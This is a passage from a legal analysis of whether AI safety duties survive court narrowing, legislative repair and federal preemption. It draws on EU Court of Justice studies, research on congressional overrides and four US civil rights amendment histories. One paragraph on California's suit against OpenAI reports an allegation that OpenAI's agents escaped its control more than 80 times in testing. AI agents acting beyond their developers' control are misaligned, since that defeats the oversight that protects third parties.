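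American states have also weakened their AI laws. New York rewrote its frontier AI law within months of the governor's signature, bringing it closer to California's milder version. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado repealed its AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, before July 2026. Weakening a duty is as easy for a legislature as repairing it, and so far the quick amendments to AI law have mostly weakened or delayed duties.

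### How EU lawmakers and the Court of Justice respond to each other

*Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (2016), by Larsson and Naurin, bears on what would happen if the Court of Justice narrowed the AI Act. Most of the Court's interpretive rulings start with a question from a national court, and governments and the Commission may file their views before the judges answer. Larsson and Naurin compared the positions that governments took in such cases between 1997 and 2008 with the Court's decisions. The Court tended to side with the balance of governments, and more strongly where governments could realistically have overridden the ruling. Those cases are mostly disputes over ordinary EU legislation, which a qualified majority can amend.

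Governments may simply support whichever side has the better legal argument. That would explain why the Court generally agrees with them, but it explains less well why the agreement depends on the voting rule. However, disputes over ordinary legislation differ from disputes over the treaties in many ways, and some of those differences could produce the same pattern.

If Larsson and Naurin are right, the chance of a narrowing (N) in the EU depends partly on the chance of a repair (R). A court that expects governments to reverse a ruling may never issue it, so the power to override could be useful even if it is rarely used. Governments that want a broad reading of an AI duty should say so in the first case that reaches the Court, which takes little effort.

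Martinsen's *An Ever More Powerful Court?* (2015) examines what happens after the Court rules on EU social policy and concludes that politics limits how far its decisions shape later legislation. Lawmakers wrote some rulings into law, modified others, and sometimes failed to agree on a response.

Cross-border healthcare is an example of modification. From 1998 the Court held that patients could claim reimbursement for some treatment in other member states without asking permission first. In 2011 a directive put these rights into legislation but let governments require permission for hospital stays and very costly care. The Court had based its rulings on the EU treaties, so legislation could modify the rulings but not overturn them, just as Congress cannot undo a constitutional ruling.

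The dispute over working time shows how an override can fail. In 2000 and 2003 the Court ruled that doctors who are on call at a hospital are working even while they sleep. Many governments feared the cost. The Commission proposed an amendment in 2004, and by 2008 a qualified majority in the Council backed a text under which inactive on-call time would normally not count. Parliament refused, and the talks collapsed in April 2009. Because the Court had read the workers' protection broadly, the failed override left a broad duty in place. If the Court narrowed an AI duty, Parliament could block an amendment to restore it in the same way, even if a Council majority supported the amendment.

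### Preemption as a second way to lose a state duty

A state duty can survive every court in its own state and still fall to federal law. Once a valid federal law displaces it, the state legislature cannot bring it back by rewording it, because under the US Constitution federal law prevails. Only Congress, a federal agency that made the displacing rule, or a later court ruling can do that. If P is the chance that federal law displaces the duty during the period, and P is independent of the other estimates, the earlier formula becomes

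**chance that the duty is in force at the end = (1 − P) × [1 − N(1 − RH)]**

With the earlier values of 0.4 for N and 0.6 for H, a federal duty survives with probability 0.636 if R is 0.15 and there is no risk of preemption. A state duty, with an R of 0.3, survives with probability 0.672 before preemption is counted, but a preemption risk (P) of just over 5% cancels the state's advantage. Even if the state legislature repaired every narrowing, a P of about 24% would cancel it.

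The current campaign against state AI laws began after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

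An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, so the task force must base its challenges on a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork from farms in other states. The threat to funding may matter more, since it gives a legislature a reason not to repair a duty that a court has narrowed.

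The Justice Department has so far supported at least one private lawsuit. In August 2026, it filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The filing was a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The Minnesota law is very different from a frontier safety duty. xAI had also sued Colorado over its AI Act in April (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*), and the state repealed the Act within about three months.

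In November the Department created another AI group, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

Congress is the larger danger to state duties because it can displace them outright. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act both have preemption clauses. The latter, a House draft released by three Republicans and three Democrats in June 2026, would bar state laws about model development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, says AB 2013 would be preempted and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

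Making a state duty federal keeps much of its content, and state attorneys general could still enforce it. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Any later repair would also have to pass Congress. Trahan's office argues that the federal government can implement these standards better. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would stop states from responding to new harms.

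Courts would also have to interpret the preemption clause, and a narrow reading of it would help the states. The draft does not preempt state laws on the use or deployment of AI, and many state duties involve both development and deployment. A judge who read "development" narrowly might therefore find that the clause does not preempt a rule on what a company must publish when it releases a model. The three-year limit adds uncertainty, because a state law might become enforceable again in year four if the state had not repealed it.

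Stan reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a Senate bill that would also preempt state AI laws, but had not published a text by mid-September. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, noted that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress on 16 November, even with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 99 to 1 vote is a reason not to assume that any of these proposals will pass. But senior members of both parties are drafting preemption clauses, so a P below 10% over ten years would be hard to defend.

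### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. In the caption, the state does not ask the court to interpret SB 53.

SB 53, the frontier AI law, could still become an issue in the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let a plaintiff show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it broke another statute. If the attorney general argues that OpenAI broke SB 53, the judge may have to decide what one of its terms means, but a case that rests on misleading statements and unsafe testing can end without the court interpreting the statute.

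The general laws may have been the easier choice. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Reports under SB 53 might not have provided those details, because the state laws mostly define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. General laws are also more likely to survive preemption. The Great American AI Act would not preempt state laws of general applicability, so a suit for nuisance or unfair competition could go ahead in the years when California could not enforce much of SB 53.

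## Judging whether courts will follow the repair

An override restores a duty only if judges apply the new words. *After the Override* (Broughman and Widiss, 2017) provides the main evidence on whether they do. It compares what happens to a Supreme Court decision after Congress overrides it with what happens after the Court overrules it. Lawyers usually treat the two events as equivalent. If they are right, later courts should stop relying on the old decision at about the same speed in both cases.

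### Citations after an override

Broughman and Widiss compared three groups of Supreme Court decisions: those the Court later overruled, those Congress later overrode, and a control group that neither had repudiated. They matched the control group to the others by subject, year and other features. They used Shepard's, a Lexis legal citation service, to count how often other courts cited each decision, generally from five years before the overruling or override to ten years after.

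*Communication Breakdown*, a later article by Widiss, explains how the researchers counted citations. For each year, they added up a decision's positive and neutral citations and subtracted the negative ones, such as a warning that a later case or statute had displaced the decision. They then divided the result by the decision's yearly average before the event, so a ratio of 0.7 means that net citations have fallen by 30%.

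The control group is necessary because courts cite most decisions less as they age. Difference-in-differences measures how much each group changed and subtracts the change in the control group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yearly net citations fall from 20 to 15 in the control group, from 20 to 14 after an override and from 20 to 8 after an overruling. Ageing explains a drop of 5, which leaves a drop of 1 for the override and 7 for the overruling. This works only if citations would otherwise have fallen by the same amount in all three groups. Matching makes that more plausible but cannot guarantee it, since Congress may be more likely to act on subjects that people are litigating heavily.

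In the real data, net citations fell quickly after an overruling, but after an override they declined slowly, almost exactly as in the control group. Ten years after an override, courts were still citing most of the overridden decisions widely.

Citations may fall less after an override because Congress tends to displace less of a decision than the Court does. Broughman and Widiss therefore scored each override and overruling for depth, meaning how completely it rejected the old decision, and for explicitness. Deeper changes led to larger drops in both groups, but citations fell further after overrulings at every level of depth. The same was true at every level of explicitness.

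The researchers also looked at citations to the specific point of law that Congress or the Court had displaced. Legal databases divide a decision into headnotes, which are short summaries of its separate points of law, and Shepard's Citations shows which headnote a later citation concerns. For a random subset of decisions, the researchers marked by hand the headnotes that the override or overruling had displaced. Citations to those headnotes fell noticeably after an override, so overrides have some effect, but the drop was much larger after an overruling.

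Timing could also distort the comparison, because courts rightly apply the old reading to conduct that came before an override. The study excluded the year of the event and the two years after it, and the general result held when the researchers excluded more or fewer years.

### Missing information or resistance

Broughman and Widiss found that citations to overridden decisions fell faster after restorative overrides, in which Congress says that the Court got the statute wrong, than after overrides that updated or clarified the law. If judges were defying Congress, citations should have fallen more slowly after restorative overrides. Broughman and Widiss conclude that courts may keep citing overridden decisions more because they lack information or find the override ambiguous than because they disagree with Congress. They also found no evidence that judges' ideology was the main cause.

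Warning flags in legal research services may explain the citation pattern. Before citing a case, a lawyer normally checks Westlaw or Lexis for a flag. Coders at both services rely mainly on what later courts have written. They add a flag almost immediately when the Supreme Court overrules itself, but after an override they usually wait until a court says that the statute has displaced the decision. According to *Communication Breakdown*, many decisions displaced by restorative overrides get a flag within months, while those displaced by updating overrides often go years without one, and some may never get one. The flags thus follow the same pattern as the citations, though publicity could be speeding up both.

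The inference is imperfect because an updating override often displaces only part of a case, so some of the continued citations are correct. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court ruled on employers who act from both lawful and unlawful motives, and held that decisions based on sex stereotypes can be discrimination. Congress displaced the first ruling in 1991, but courts still rightly cite the case for the second. The headnote check deals with much of this problem, but a court can also cite a displaced point merely as history.

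A drop in citations to an overridden decision does not prove that courts are following the override. Citations to the decisions that Congress overrode in its 2008 disability amendments fell fast, yet Widiss found that courts still applied those decisions, with some regularity, to questions the new text had settled. A judge who dislikes an override can also discuss it at length but read it narrowly, and a citation count would not show that.

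Better evidence of that kind of resistance comes from a 2004 study by the political scientist Jeb Barnes, which Widiss (2009) summarises in *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers*. Barnes drew a random sample of 100 overrides from 1974 to 1990 and looked for serious disagreement among judges afterwards, either between federal appeals courts or through repeated dissents and reversals within one. He found it after 49 of the overrides. It followed 23 of the 68 in which Congress had tried to settle the question itself, and all 21 in which Congress had left the new standard to the courts.

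Tax overrides almost always produced agreement, while civil rights overrides never did. Disagreement was also more likely to last where judges had already split along partisan lines.

These results are compatible with the citation study, because a lawyer missing an amendment and a judge reading it narrowly are separate problems. Politics may affect how judges read amendments much more than whether lawyers notice them. For AI duties, narrow reading is probably the larger danger, since the attorney general, who alone enforces California's SB 53, is unlikely to overlook an amendment to it. Missed amendments matter more in fields where private people sue, sometimes without a lawyer.

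Barnes's figures also give a rough estimate of H, the chance that a repair holds. Judges reached broad agreement after 45 of the 68 overrides that tried to settle the question, or 66%. H may be higher than that, since most courts can enforce a duty while a few disagree about it, or lower, since judges can agree on a narrow reading. The made-up value of 0.6 used earlier is therefore reasonable for an amendment that says "deployed" includes internal use. If the amendment covered only "significant" internal use and left courts to define "significant", or if the duty had become a partisan issue, 0.3 would be a safer estimate.

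If the chance of narrowing is 0.4 and the chance of repair is 0.15, lowering H from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the duty's overall chance of survival by only about two percentage points, because a repair is unlikely. Once the legislature has passed a repair, however, H is the only probability left to estimate.

### How an overridden decision survives

Congress can pass new statutory text, but it technically cannot overrule a court decision. The old decision stands until a court decides how the new text affects it. If the same facts come up again, the new text settles the case. According to Widiss, the problem arises in later cases that resemble the old one but fall just outside the new text.

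Suppose that Congress has amended the invented Act so that "deployed" includes use inside the developer's own organisation. A developer now gives an unreleased model to an outside testing firm. The firm's staff run it, and its agents damage a third company's servers. The testers are not customers, and the use did not take place inside the developer's organisation. A court could understand the override in any of these ways:

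- **As an exception.** Congress accepted the old ruling that a model is deployed when customers can use it, and added internal use. Outside testing is neither, so the developer need not report.
- **As a correction.** Congress rejected the idea that deployment depends on customers. Internal use was the example in front of it, and the word also covers testing by another firm.
- **As a cancellation.** The old ruling no longer counts for anything, and the court goes back to the law as it stood before, including the agency's regulation.

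Widiss found that courts often choose the exception, citing the old interpretive principle *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, that mentioning one thing implies leaving out others. On this view, Congress named internal use and so must have meant to exclude outside testing. Widiss replies that this reasoning may suit a new statute but not an override, because Congress tends to write an override around the facts of the case that provoked it. For instance, after Congress declared that pregnancy discrimination is sex discrimination, some courts still used the overridden reasoning to reject claims about breastfeeding.

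Under the exception reading, a court may infer that Congress, by rejecting a ruling on one set of facts, approved of it on all others. This is perverse, because courts and scholars have long doubted that Congress approves of a ruling merely because it leaves the ruling alone.

Judges can reason this way without being hostile to the duty. A trial judge must follow a Supreme Court decision unless Congress has clearly displaced it, and Widiss thinks lower-court judges worry far more about being reversed by a higher court than about being overridden by Congress. Treating the override as an exception lets the judge obey both the Court and Congress.

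The old reading can also survive in other statutes. If a separate law required security measures for "deployed" frontier models and Congress had not amended it, a court might keep the customers-only meaning there. *Communication Breakdown* describes how this happened in employment discrimination law. Congress changed the causation test in one statute in 1991, and the Supreme Court later treated Congress's failure to change the others as deliberate. A similar problem could arise with state AI laws. A New York court interpreting a term that its statute shares with California's might find a Californian ruling persuasive even after California's legislature had overridden it.

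The Supreme Court has sometimes chosen cancellation. In *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008), it read another part of the 1991 legislation as restoring older case law that protected workers from retaliation, although the new text did not mention retaliation. Two justices dissented, arguing that the text did not cover it. A drafter therefore cannot safely predict which approach a court will take.

### Widiss's presumptions and the objections to them

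Widiss wants courts to start from the assumption that Congress rejected more than the bare result. In their current form, set out in *Communication Breakdown*, the proposals are two presumptions that a party can rebut:

1. An override displaces both the result and the reasoning of the earlier decision.
2. Courts should read similar wording in other statutes in line with the override, if that wording can reasonably bear the meaning.

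The 2009 version had the first presumption but added a firm rule that lower courts no longer have to follow the overridden interpretation. Without that rule, a trial judge could hardly reconsider what "deployed" means, because the Supreme Court's reading would still be binding.

In the testing-firm case, the judge would presume that Congress had rejected the customers-only reading and would then interpret the original word and the amendment together. The developer could still win by pointing to a phrase such as "provided, however", which usually signals an exception, or by showing that the old ruling matched a long-standing interpretation that Congress had changed only slightly. The presumption would not apply to constitutional rulings or unrelated parts of the old decision. In a criminal case, the rule of lenity would still favour a narrow reading.

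Widiss thinks Congress should try to write clearer overrides, but argues that this can't fully solve the problem because nobody can foresee every set of facts or find every statute with similar wording. Widiss adds that each extra sentence would give opponents more to fight over, so overrides would become rarer. This argument is good for related statutes but weaker for the old decision's main reasoning, which a sponsor can often reject in a sentence.

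The presumptions might also give sponsors more than they won, for example if developers had dropped their opposition to the amendment because it left outside testing alone. Widiss answers that courts would still be applying the text, and that narrow wording would still support a narrow reading. That protects such a bargain only if it left some trace in the text or, for judges who consult it, the legislative record. But the exception reading can give opponents a limit they never obtained from Congress.

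Brudney and Leib (2019), in *Statutory Interpretation as “Interbranch Dialogue”?*, question an assumption behind the proposal, writing that people often invoke the idea of a dialogue between courts and legislatures as "little more than a slogan". A presumption of disapproval makes sense if legislators knew about the old ruling and disliked it, but much less sense if a large rewrite displaced the ruling by accident. The case for the presumptions is therefore strongest for restorative overrides.

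Some lawyers would object to letting trial judges decide that a Supreme Court interpretation has lapsed. Widiss considers a milder alternative, in which trial judges follow the old decision but state their doubts so that the Supreme Court can take up the question. She rejects it because some questions would never reach the Supreme Court and courts could decide others wrongly for years. Another worry about the fresh analysis is that a determined judge could carry it out and reach the old result anyway. Widiss accepts that this would happen but thinks having to give reasons would still help.

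Her case studies all come from employment discrimination, where partisan disagreement may make shadow precedents unusually common. She argues that the presumptions would change little in fields where courts already follow overrides. She admits that they could make the law less predictable, which may be a more serious problem for commercial statutes. An AI reporting duty shares features with both commercial and employment discrimination law, because companies need to know when to report and the subject may become partisan.

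A drafter should not count on courts adopting the presumptions, especially since the Supreme Court's treatment of the 1991 amendments conflicts with the second. Congress could enact the presumptions, but scholars disagree about whether it may tell courts in advance how to interpret statutes.

### Warning signs after an override

Most of these signs come from mistakes that *Communication Breakdown* found after the 2008 disability amendments. The fourth comes from how courts turn an override into an exception.

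- The events took place after the amendment came into force, but the court's opinion does not mention it.
- The opinion acknowledges the amendment and then applies the old test to a question that the new words answer.
- The opinion relies on an appeals court ruling that was itself based on the overridden decision.
- The opinion stresses that Congress changed only one phrase or only one statute.
- Several courts repeat the same mistaken account of the amendment and cite one another for it.

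Cases that the duty's supporters won need checking too. Many of the mistakes Widiss found may not have changed who won, because the courts had other grounds for their decisions. But later courts could still copy the faulty reasoning.

A missing warning in Westlaw or Lexis is weak evidence that the old decision is still good law. As of 2020, Westlaw gave an overridden Supreme Court decision its most serious warning, a red flag, only if the Supreme Court itself had said that the statute displaced the decision. About 20% of overridden decisions had a red flag. Widiss expects even longer delays in flagging lower-court decisions. Because so few parties can sue under AI safety laws, years might pass before any court hears a case in which it could make the statement that leads to a flag.

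It is safer to look up every later case that cites the old decision and check whether the events in each one happened before or after the amendment took effect. If a court has applied the old reading to later events, the attorney general or agency can point out the mistake in its next brief, before other courts repeat it.

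## Learning from four repairs followed over decades

This section follows four overrides from the first ruling to the present to see how judges treat the particular words of an override, which citation counts across hundreds of decisions don't show. The overrides concern pregnancy, proof of an employer's motive, disability and voting. In each one, the Supreme Court read a civil rights statute narrowly and Congress responded by amending it. Courts have since had between 18 and 48 years to apply the amendments.

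### Pregnancy

In the 1970s, General Electric gave its workers disability pay for every short-term condition except pregnancy. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate "because of" sex. In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), six justices upheld the plan. They reasoned that it did not classify workers by sex, because it divided them into pregnant women and everyone else, and the second group included women as well as men. As Widiss recounts, the ruling contradicted a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which administers Title VII, and the decisions of all six federal appeals courts that had considered the question.

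Congress answered in less than two years with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978. Its first clause expanded the meaning of "because of sex" to include, but not be limited to, discrimination over "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". Its second clause required employers to treat women affected by pregnancy the same as other people who were "similar in their ability or inability to work".

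The Supreme Court at first read the 1978 Act broadly. In *Newport News Shipbuilding v. EEOC* (1983), it held that Congress had rejected both the result in *Gilbert* and the test of discrimination used there. Yet in 1990 a federal judge in Kentucky found no significant difference between a claim about breastfeeding and *Gilbert*, and asked only whether some later change in the law helped the plaintiff. The judge ruled against her because breastfeeding was not one of the conditions named in the Act, despite the Act's words "not limited to". In 2007 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning about a health plan that excluded contraceptives. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had adopted the *Gilbert* dissenters' broader view of sex discrimination.

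*Gilbert* also still applied to events before Congress overrode it in 1978. Until the late 1970s, AT&T gave women less pension credit for pregnancy leave than it gave other workers for disability leave. In *AT&T v. Hulteen* (2009), the Supreme Court let the company keep paying the smaller pensions because the leave rules had been lawful under *Gilbert* when the women took their leave.

The second clause reached the Court in 2015. Peggy Young drove a delivery van for UPS, which required its drivers to be able to lift 70 pounds. When she became pregnant, her doctor told her to lift no more than 20. UPS gave lighter work to drivers who had been injured on the job, had a legally recognised disability or had lost their federal driving certification, but not to Young. She argued that the law entitled her to the same treatment as those drivers. UPS argued that it had treated her like any worker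 injured off the job.

In *Young v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected both readings. The justices thought Young's would give pregnant workers a right to the best treatment any other group received, and that the company's would make the second clause almost redundant. They adopted an intermediate reading by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Young v. United Parcel Service*, a worker can make an initial case by showing that the employer refused to accommodate her but accommodated others with similar limits. The employer may then offer a legitimate reason, and the worker can reply that the reason is too weak to justify the burden on pregnant women.

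*Young* partly narrowed the law again. It revived the driver's claim, but it replaced a short command to treat people the same with a test that is hard to predict. The justices gave little weight to EEOC guidance supporting a broader reading because the agency had published it only after they agreed to hear the case and it conflicted with the government's earlier position. A Better Balance, a group that campaigns for pregnant workers, reported in 2019 that employers had won more than two-thirds of the later cases it reviewed.

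Congress acted again in December 2022, almost eight years after *Young*, when it attached the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act to a large spending bill. The Act drops the comparison between workers and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnancy-related limitations unless that would cause them undue hardship. Roll Call wrote in 2026 that 2009 was the last time Congress passed a law directly in response to a Supreme Court ruling. That claim depends on the word "directly", because the 2022 Act left the Court's reading of the 1978 text in place but gave workers another route to the same result.

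The new duty remains in force. But the 2022 Act, the second repair, reused the phrase "related medical conditions", which the EEOC interpreted to include abortion in its 2024 regulations under the Act. In May 2025, less than three years after Congress passed the Act, a federal judge in Louisiana set aside the regulations' coverage of elective abortions.

### Proof of motive

An employer may have several reasons for a decision, some lawful and some not. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had refused Ann Hopkins a partnership after partners complained about both her manner with staff and her lack of femininity. The justices disagreed about what Hopkins had to prove. Four thought she had to show only that sex had played a motivating part in the decision. Justice O'Connor, whose opinion courts generally treat as controlling, required direct evidence that sex had been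 a substantial factor. Both opinions let the employer escape liability entirely by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 changed both rules about two and a half years later. A plaintiff now wins by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor for any employment practice". An employer that proves it would have acted the same way regardless no longer escapes liability, but the court cannot then award damages or order the worker's reinstatement.

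This text has held up well in the cases it plainly covers. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), a unanimous Supreme Court refused to add O'Connor's requirement of direct evidence to it. Trouble came because Congress did not add the new test to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act or to the part of Title VII that protects workers from retaliation when they complain, though both also use the phrase "because of". Widiss notes that a House committee asked courts in its report to interpret other laws modelled on Title VII consistently with the amended version, but Congress did not include that request in the statute.

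Lower courts soon had to decide what the omission meant. In a 1997 retaliation case, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia saw that the omission could support either side. Courts had long applied the rules for discrimination cases to retaliation cases, so Congress might have thought a separate amendment unnecessary. The court nevertheless applied *Price Waterhouse*, because the new words mentioned only discrimination.

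The Supreme Court went further in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). Jack Gross, a 54-year-old insurance worker, said his employer had demoted him because of his age. The parties had argued about what type of evidence he needed, but five justices decided a more basic question. They held that a plaintiff under the age law must prove that the employer would not have acted without the unlawful motive. Congress had amended the age law in 1991 without adding the "motivating factor" test, and the justices inferred that the omission was deliberate.

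The majority also declined to apply *Price Waterhouse* to the age law. Under *Price Waterhouse*, the burden of proof at least moved to the employer at some point, so older workers were left with a harder test than the one Congress had rejected as too harsh for victims of sex discrimination. *Gross* shows sponsors that a neighbouring provision can end up worse off than if it had stayed under the old ruling.

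*University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) did the same for retaliation, again by five votes to four. The majority had reasonable textual arguments. The 1991 provision lists five characteristics and does not mention retaliation, and Congress placed it in the section on discrimination rather than in one covering all Title VII claims. The majority also worried that, under an easier test, a worker who expected to be dismissed could make a weak complaint of discrimination and then claim the dismissal was retaliation. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that the Court had long treated retaliation for a discrimination complaint as a form of discrimination, and she called for another civil rights restoration act.

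In 2020, all nine justices applied similar reasoning in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* to an older statute on racial discrimination in contracts. Several appeals courts have extended *Gross* to disability cases.

A change of one word in the statement of purpose caused further trouble. The bill that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in 1990 described its aim as "restoring" civil rights protections. The Act he signed in 1991 used "expanding" instead, wording taken from a Republican proposal. In 1994 the Supreme Court relied partly on that change when it refused to apply the new law to events before its passage. The majority in a 2007 case about unequal pay quoted "expanding" while relying on the reasoning of another decision that the 1991 Act had overridden. Congress reversed the 2007 ruling with the Lilly Ledbetter Act, but the episode shows that a compromise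 over the preamble can help courts justify a narrow reading later.

The House of Representatives passed a bill to reverse *Gross* in January 2020, but the Senate did not take it up. More than seventeen years after the ruling, Congress has not restored the easier test for older workers, while the 1991 test still governs ordinary discrimination claims under Title VII. From a drafting standpoint, the two outcomes differ because of a list of section numbers.

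### Disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) protects people with an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), severely short-sighted twin sisters applied to be airline pilots. They saw well with glasses, but the airline rejected them because their eyesight without glasses was too poor. Seven justices held that courts must judge an impairment after correction, so the sisters were not disabled and could not sue.

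The majority found support in the statute's preamble, where Congress had written that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. Many more people than that need glasses, so the justices concluded that Congress could not have meant to count corrected conditions. Congress had presumably included the figure to show how serious the problem was, but the justices treated it as a limit on how many people the statute could cover.

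*Toyota Motor Manufacturing v. Williams* (2002) narrowed the definition further. A unanimous Court said that judges should interpret its terms strictly "to create a demanding standard", and that the impairment had to restrict activities central to most people's daily lives. After the two rulings, many people with epilepsy, diabetes and similar conditions were not disabled enough to sue if their medication worked. If it failed, their employer could say that they were unable to do the job.

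Congress took nine years to answer *Sutton* and nearly seven to answer *Toyota*. The ADA Amendments Act of 2008 left much less to inference than the other three repairs did:

- Its findings and purposes named *Sutton* and *Toyota* and rejected their reasoning as well as their results. Congress also deleted the sentence about 43 million people.
- A rule of construction told courts to interpret the definition of disability in favour of broad coverage, as far as the terms of the Act permit.
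- Specific provisions told courts to ignore the benefits of medication and most other aids, and to judge a condition that comes and goes by its effects when it is active. A list of major life activities now included bodily functions such as the growth of cells.
- Agencies received express authority to define the terms. The justices in *Sutton* had doubted whether any agency had that authority.

Disability groups and employers' organisations had negotiated most of this, and both sides made concessions. Ordinary glasses still count as a correction, so the *Sutton* sisters would still not meet the main definition, although the Act restricts employers' use of eyesight tests. People whom an employer merely regards as disabled can no longer claim accommodation. An earlier version passed the House by 402 votes to 17, and the final text passed the Senate without opposition.

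### Case outcomes before and after the 2008 Act

In a 1999 study of reported trial court decisions under the original Act, law professor Ruth Colker found that employers had won more than 93%. Most of those decisions came before *Sutton*, so lower courts were already siding with employers before the rulings of 1999 and 2002 confirmed that approach.

In 2013, Stephen Befort, another law professor, measured the effect of the amendment. The 2008 Act applied only to events from January 2009 onwards, so for several years federal courts were deciding cases under the old law and the new law at the same time. Befort compared reported rulings from the two groups at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case before trial. Comparing decisions from the same years removes much of the effect of changes in the courts themselves.

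| Question the judge decided | Employer won under the old law | Employer won under the 2008 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is the worker disabled? | 74% | 46% |
| Is the worker qualified for the job? | 48% | 70% |

The first row is the best evidence in any of the four histories that an override changed results. Employers' success rate on the question Congress had tried to settle fell by 28 percentage points, to 46%. That is still high for a definition that courts must read as broadly as its terms permit. Some of the losing plaintiffs had presumably offered poor medical evidence. In other cases, judges applied the old standard by mistake, the problem that *Communication Breakdown* documents. Nicole Porter examined such losses ten years after the Act took effect and, in her subtitle, attributed them to "Ignorance, Incompetence, and Possibly Animus".

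The second row shows employers doing better on qualification, which Congress had left mostly alone. One possible cause is that weaker cases that would once have failed on the definition of disability now failed on qualification instead. Another is that judges who were sceptical of these claims began rejecting them on that ground. Befort's figures cannot distinguish the two. They also leave out settlements and unreported rulings, so they do not show how many more workers received an accommodation without a court case.

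The amended definition is still intact in 2026. The Supreme Court has not narrowed it in 18 years, and none of the other repairs has as good a record over its whole life. The Court has instead narrowed the neighbouring term, "qualified individual". In *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025), it held that a retired firefighter could not sue over a cut in her health benefits, because the Act's employment provisions protect a qualified individual who holds or wants a job. An amendment to the invented AI Act could lead to a similar dispute. If Congress settled the meaning of "deployed", developers' lawyers would have good reason to dispute the meaning of "serious".

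### Voting

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 originally banned voting practices that states used "to deny or abridge" the right to vote on account of race. In Mobile, Alabama, voters chose three city commissioners in citywide elections. Black residents made up 35% of the population, but their preferred candidates had never won. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), a plurality of four justices concluded that section 2 reached only practices adopted with a discriminatory purpose, and the challenge to Mobile's citywide elections failed.

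According to Justice Kagan's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), private plaintiffs filed 60 suits of this type in the year before *Bolden* and just 10 in the year after. Legislatures rarely admit to a racial motive, so few lawyers wanted to try to prove one.

The House voted to ban any practice that "results in" a denial of the right to vote on account of race. Senators objected that courts would read this as requiring seats in proportion to population. Senator Bob Dole arranged a compromise, which became law in June 1982, a little over two years after *Bolden*. It kept the House's words and added a second subsection to explain them. A violation exists if, "based on the totality of circumstances", members of a racial group have "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to take part in politics and elect representatives of their choice. Congress took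 most of that wording from *White v. Regester*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision. Under a proviso, nobody has a right to proportional representation. The Senate committee stated in its report that the amendment repudiated *Bolden*, but the text of the amendment did not mention the case.

*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) turned this general language into a test. Plaintiffs who challenged a district map had to show three things:

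1. The minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district.
2. Its members tended to vote together.
3. The white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the group's candidates.

Judges then considered the wider circumstances. Later decisions narrowed the law slightly. *Holder v. Hall* (1994) blocked challenges to the size of a governing body, and *Bartlett v. Strickland* (2009) required the minority group to make up more than half of the proposed district. Plaintiffs could still win without proving motive, as Black voters in Alabama did in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023).

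The first large cutback was *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), which upheld two Arizona rules on how voters could cast ballots. The majority gave judges a list of considerations that generally favour ordinary voting rules, including whether a practice was already common in 1982. Justice Kagan wrote in 2026 that no section 2 suit against a restriction of that kind had succeeded since.

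### The ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais*

About a third of Louisiana's population is Black. After the 2020 census, the state drew six congressional districts, one of them with a Black majority. A federal judge found that this probably violated section 2, and the legislature then drew a second Black-majority district. Other voters sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race and so violated the Constitution. The state replied that section 2 had required the second district. To assess that defence, the justices had to decide what section 2 requires. On 29 April 2026 they ruled, by six votes to three, that section 2 had not required the second district.

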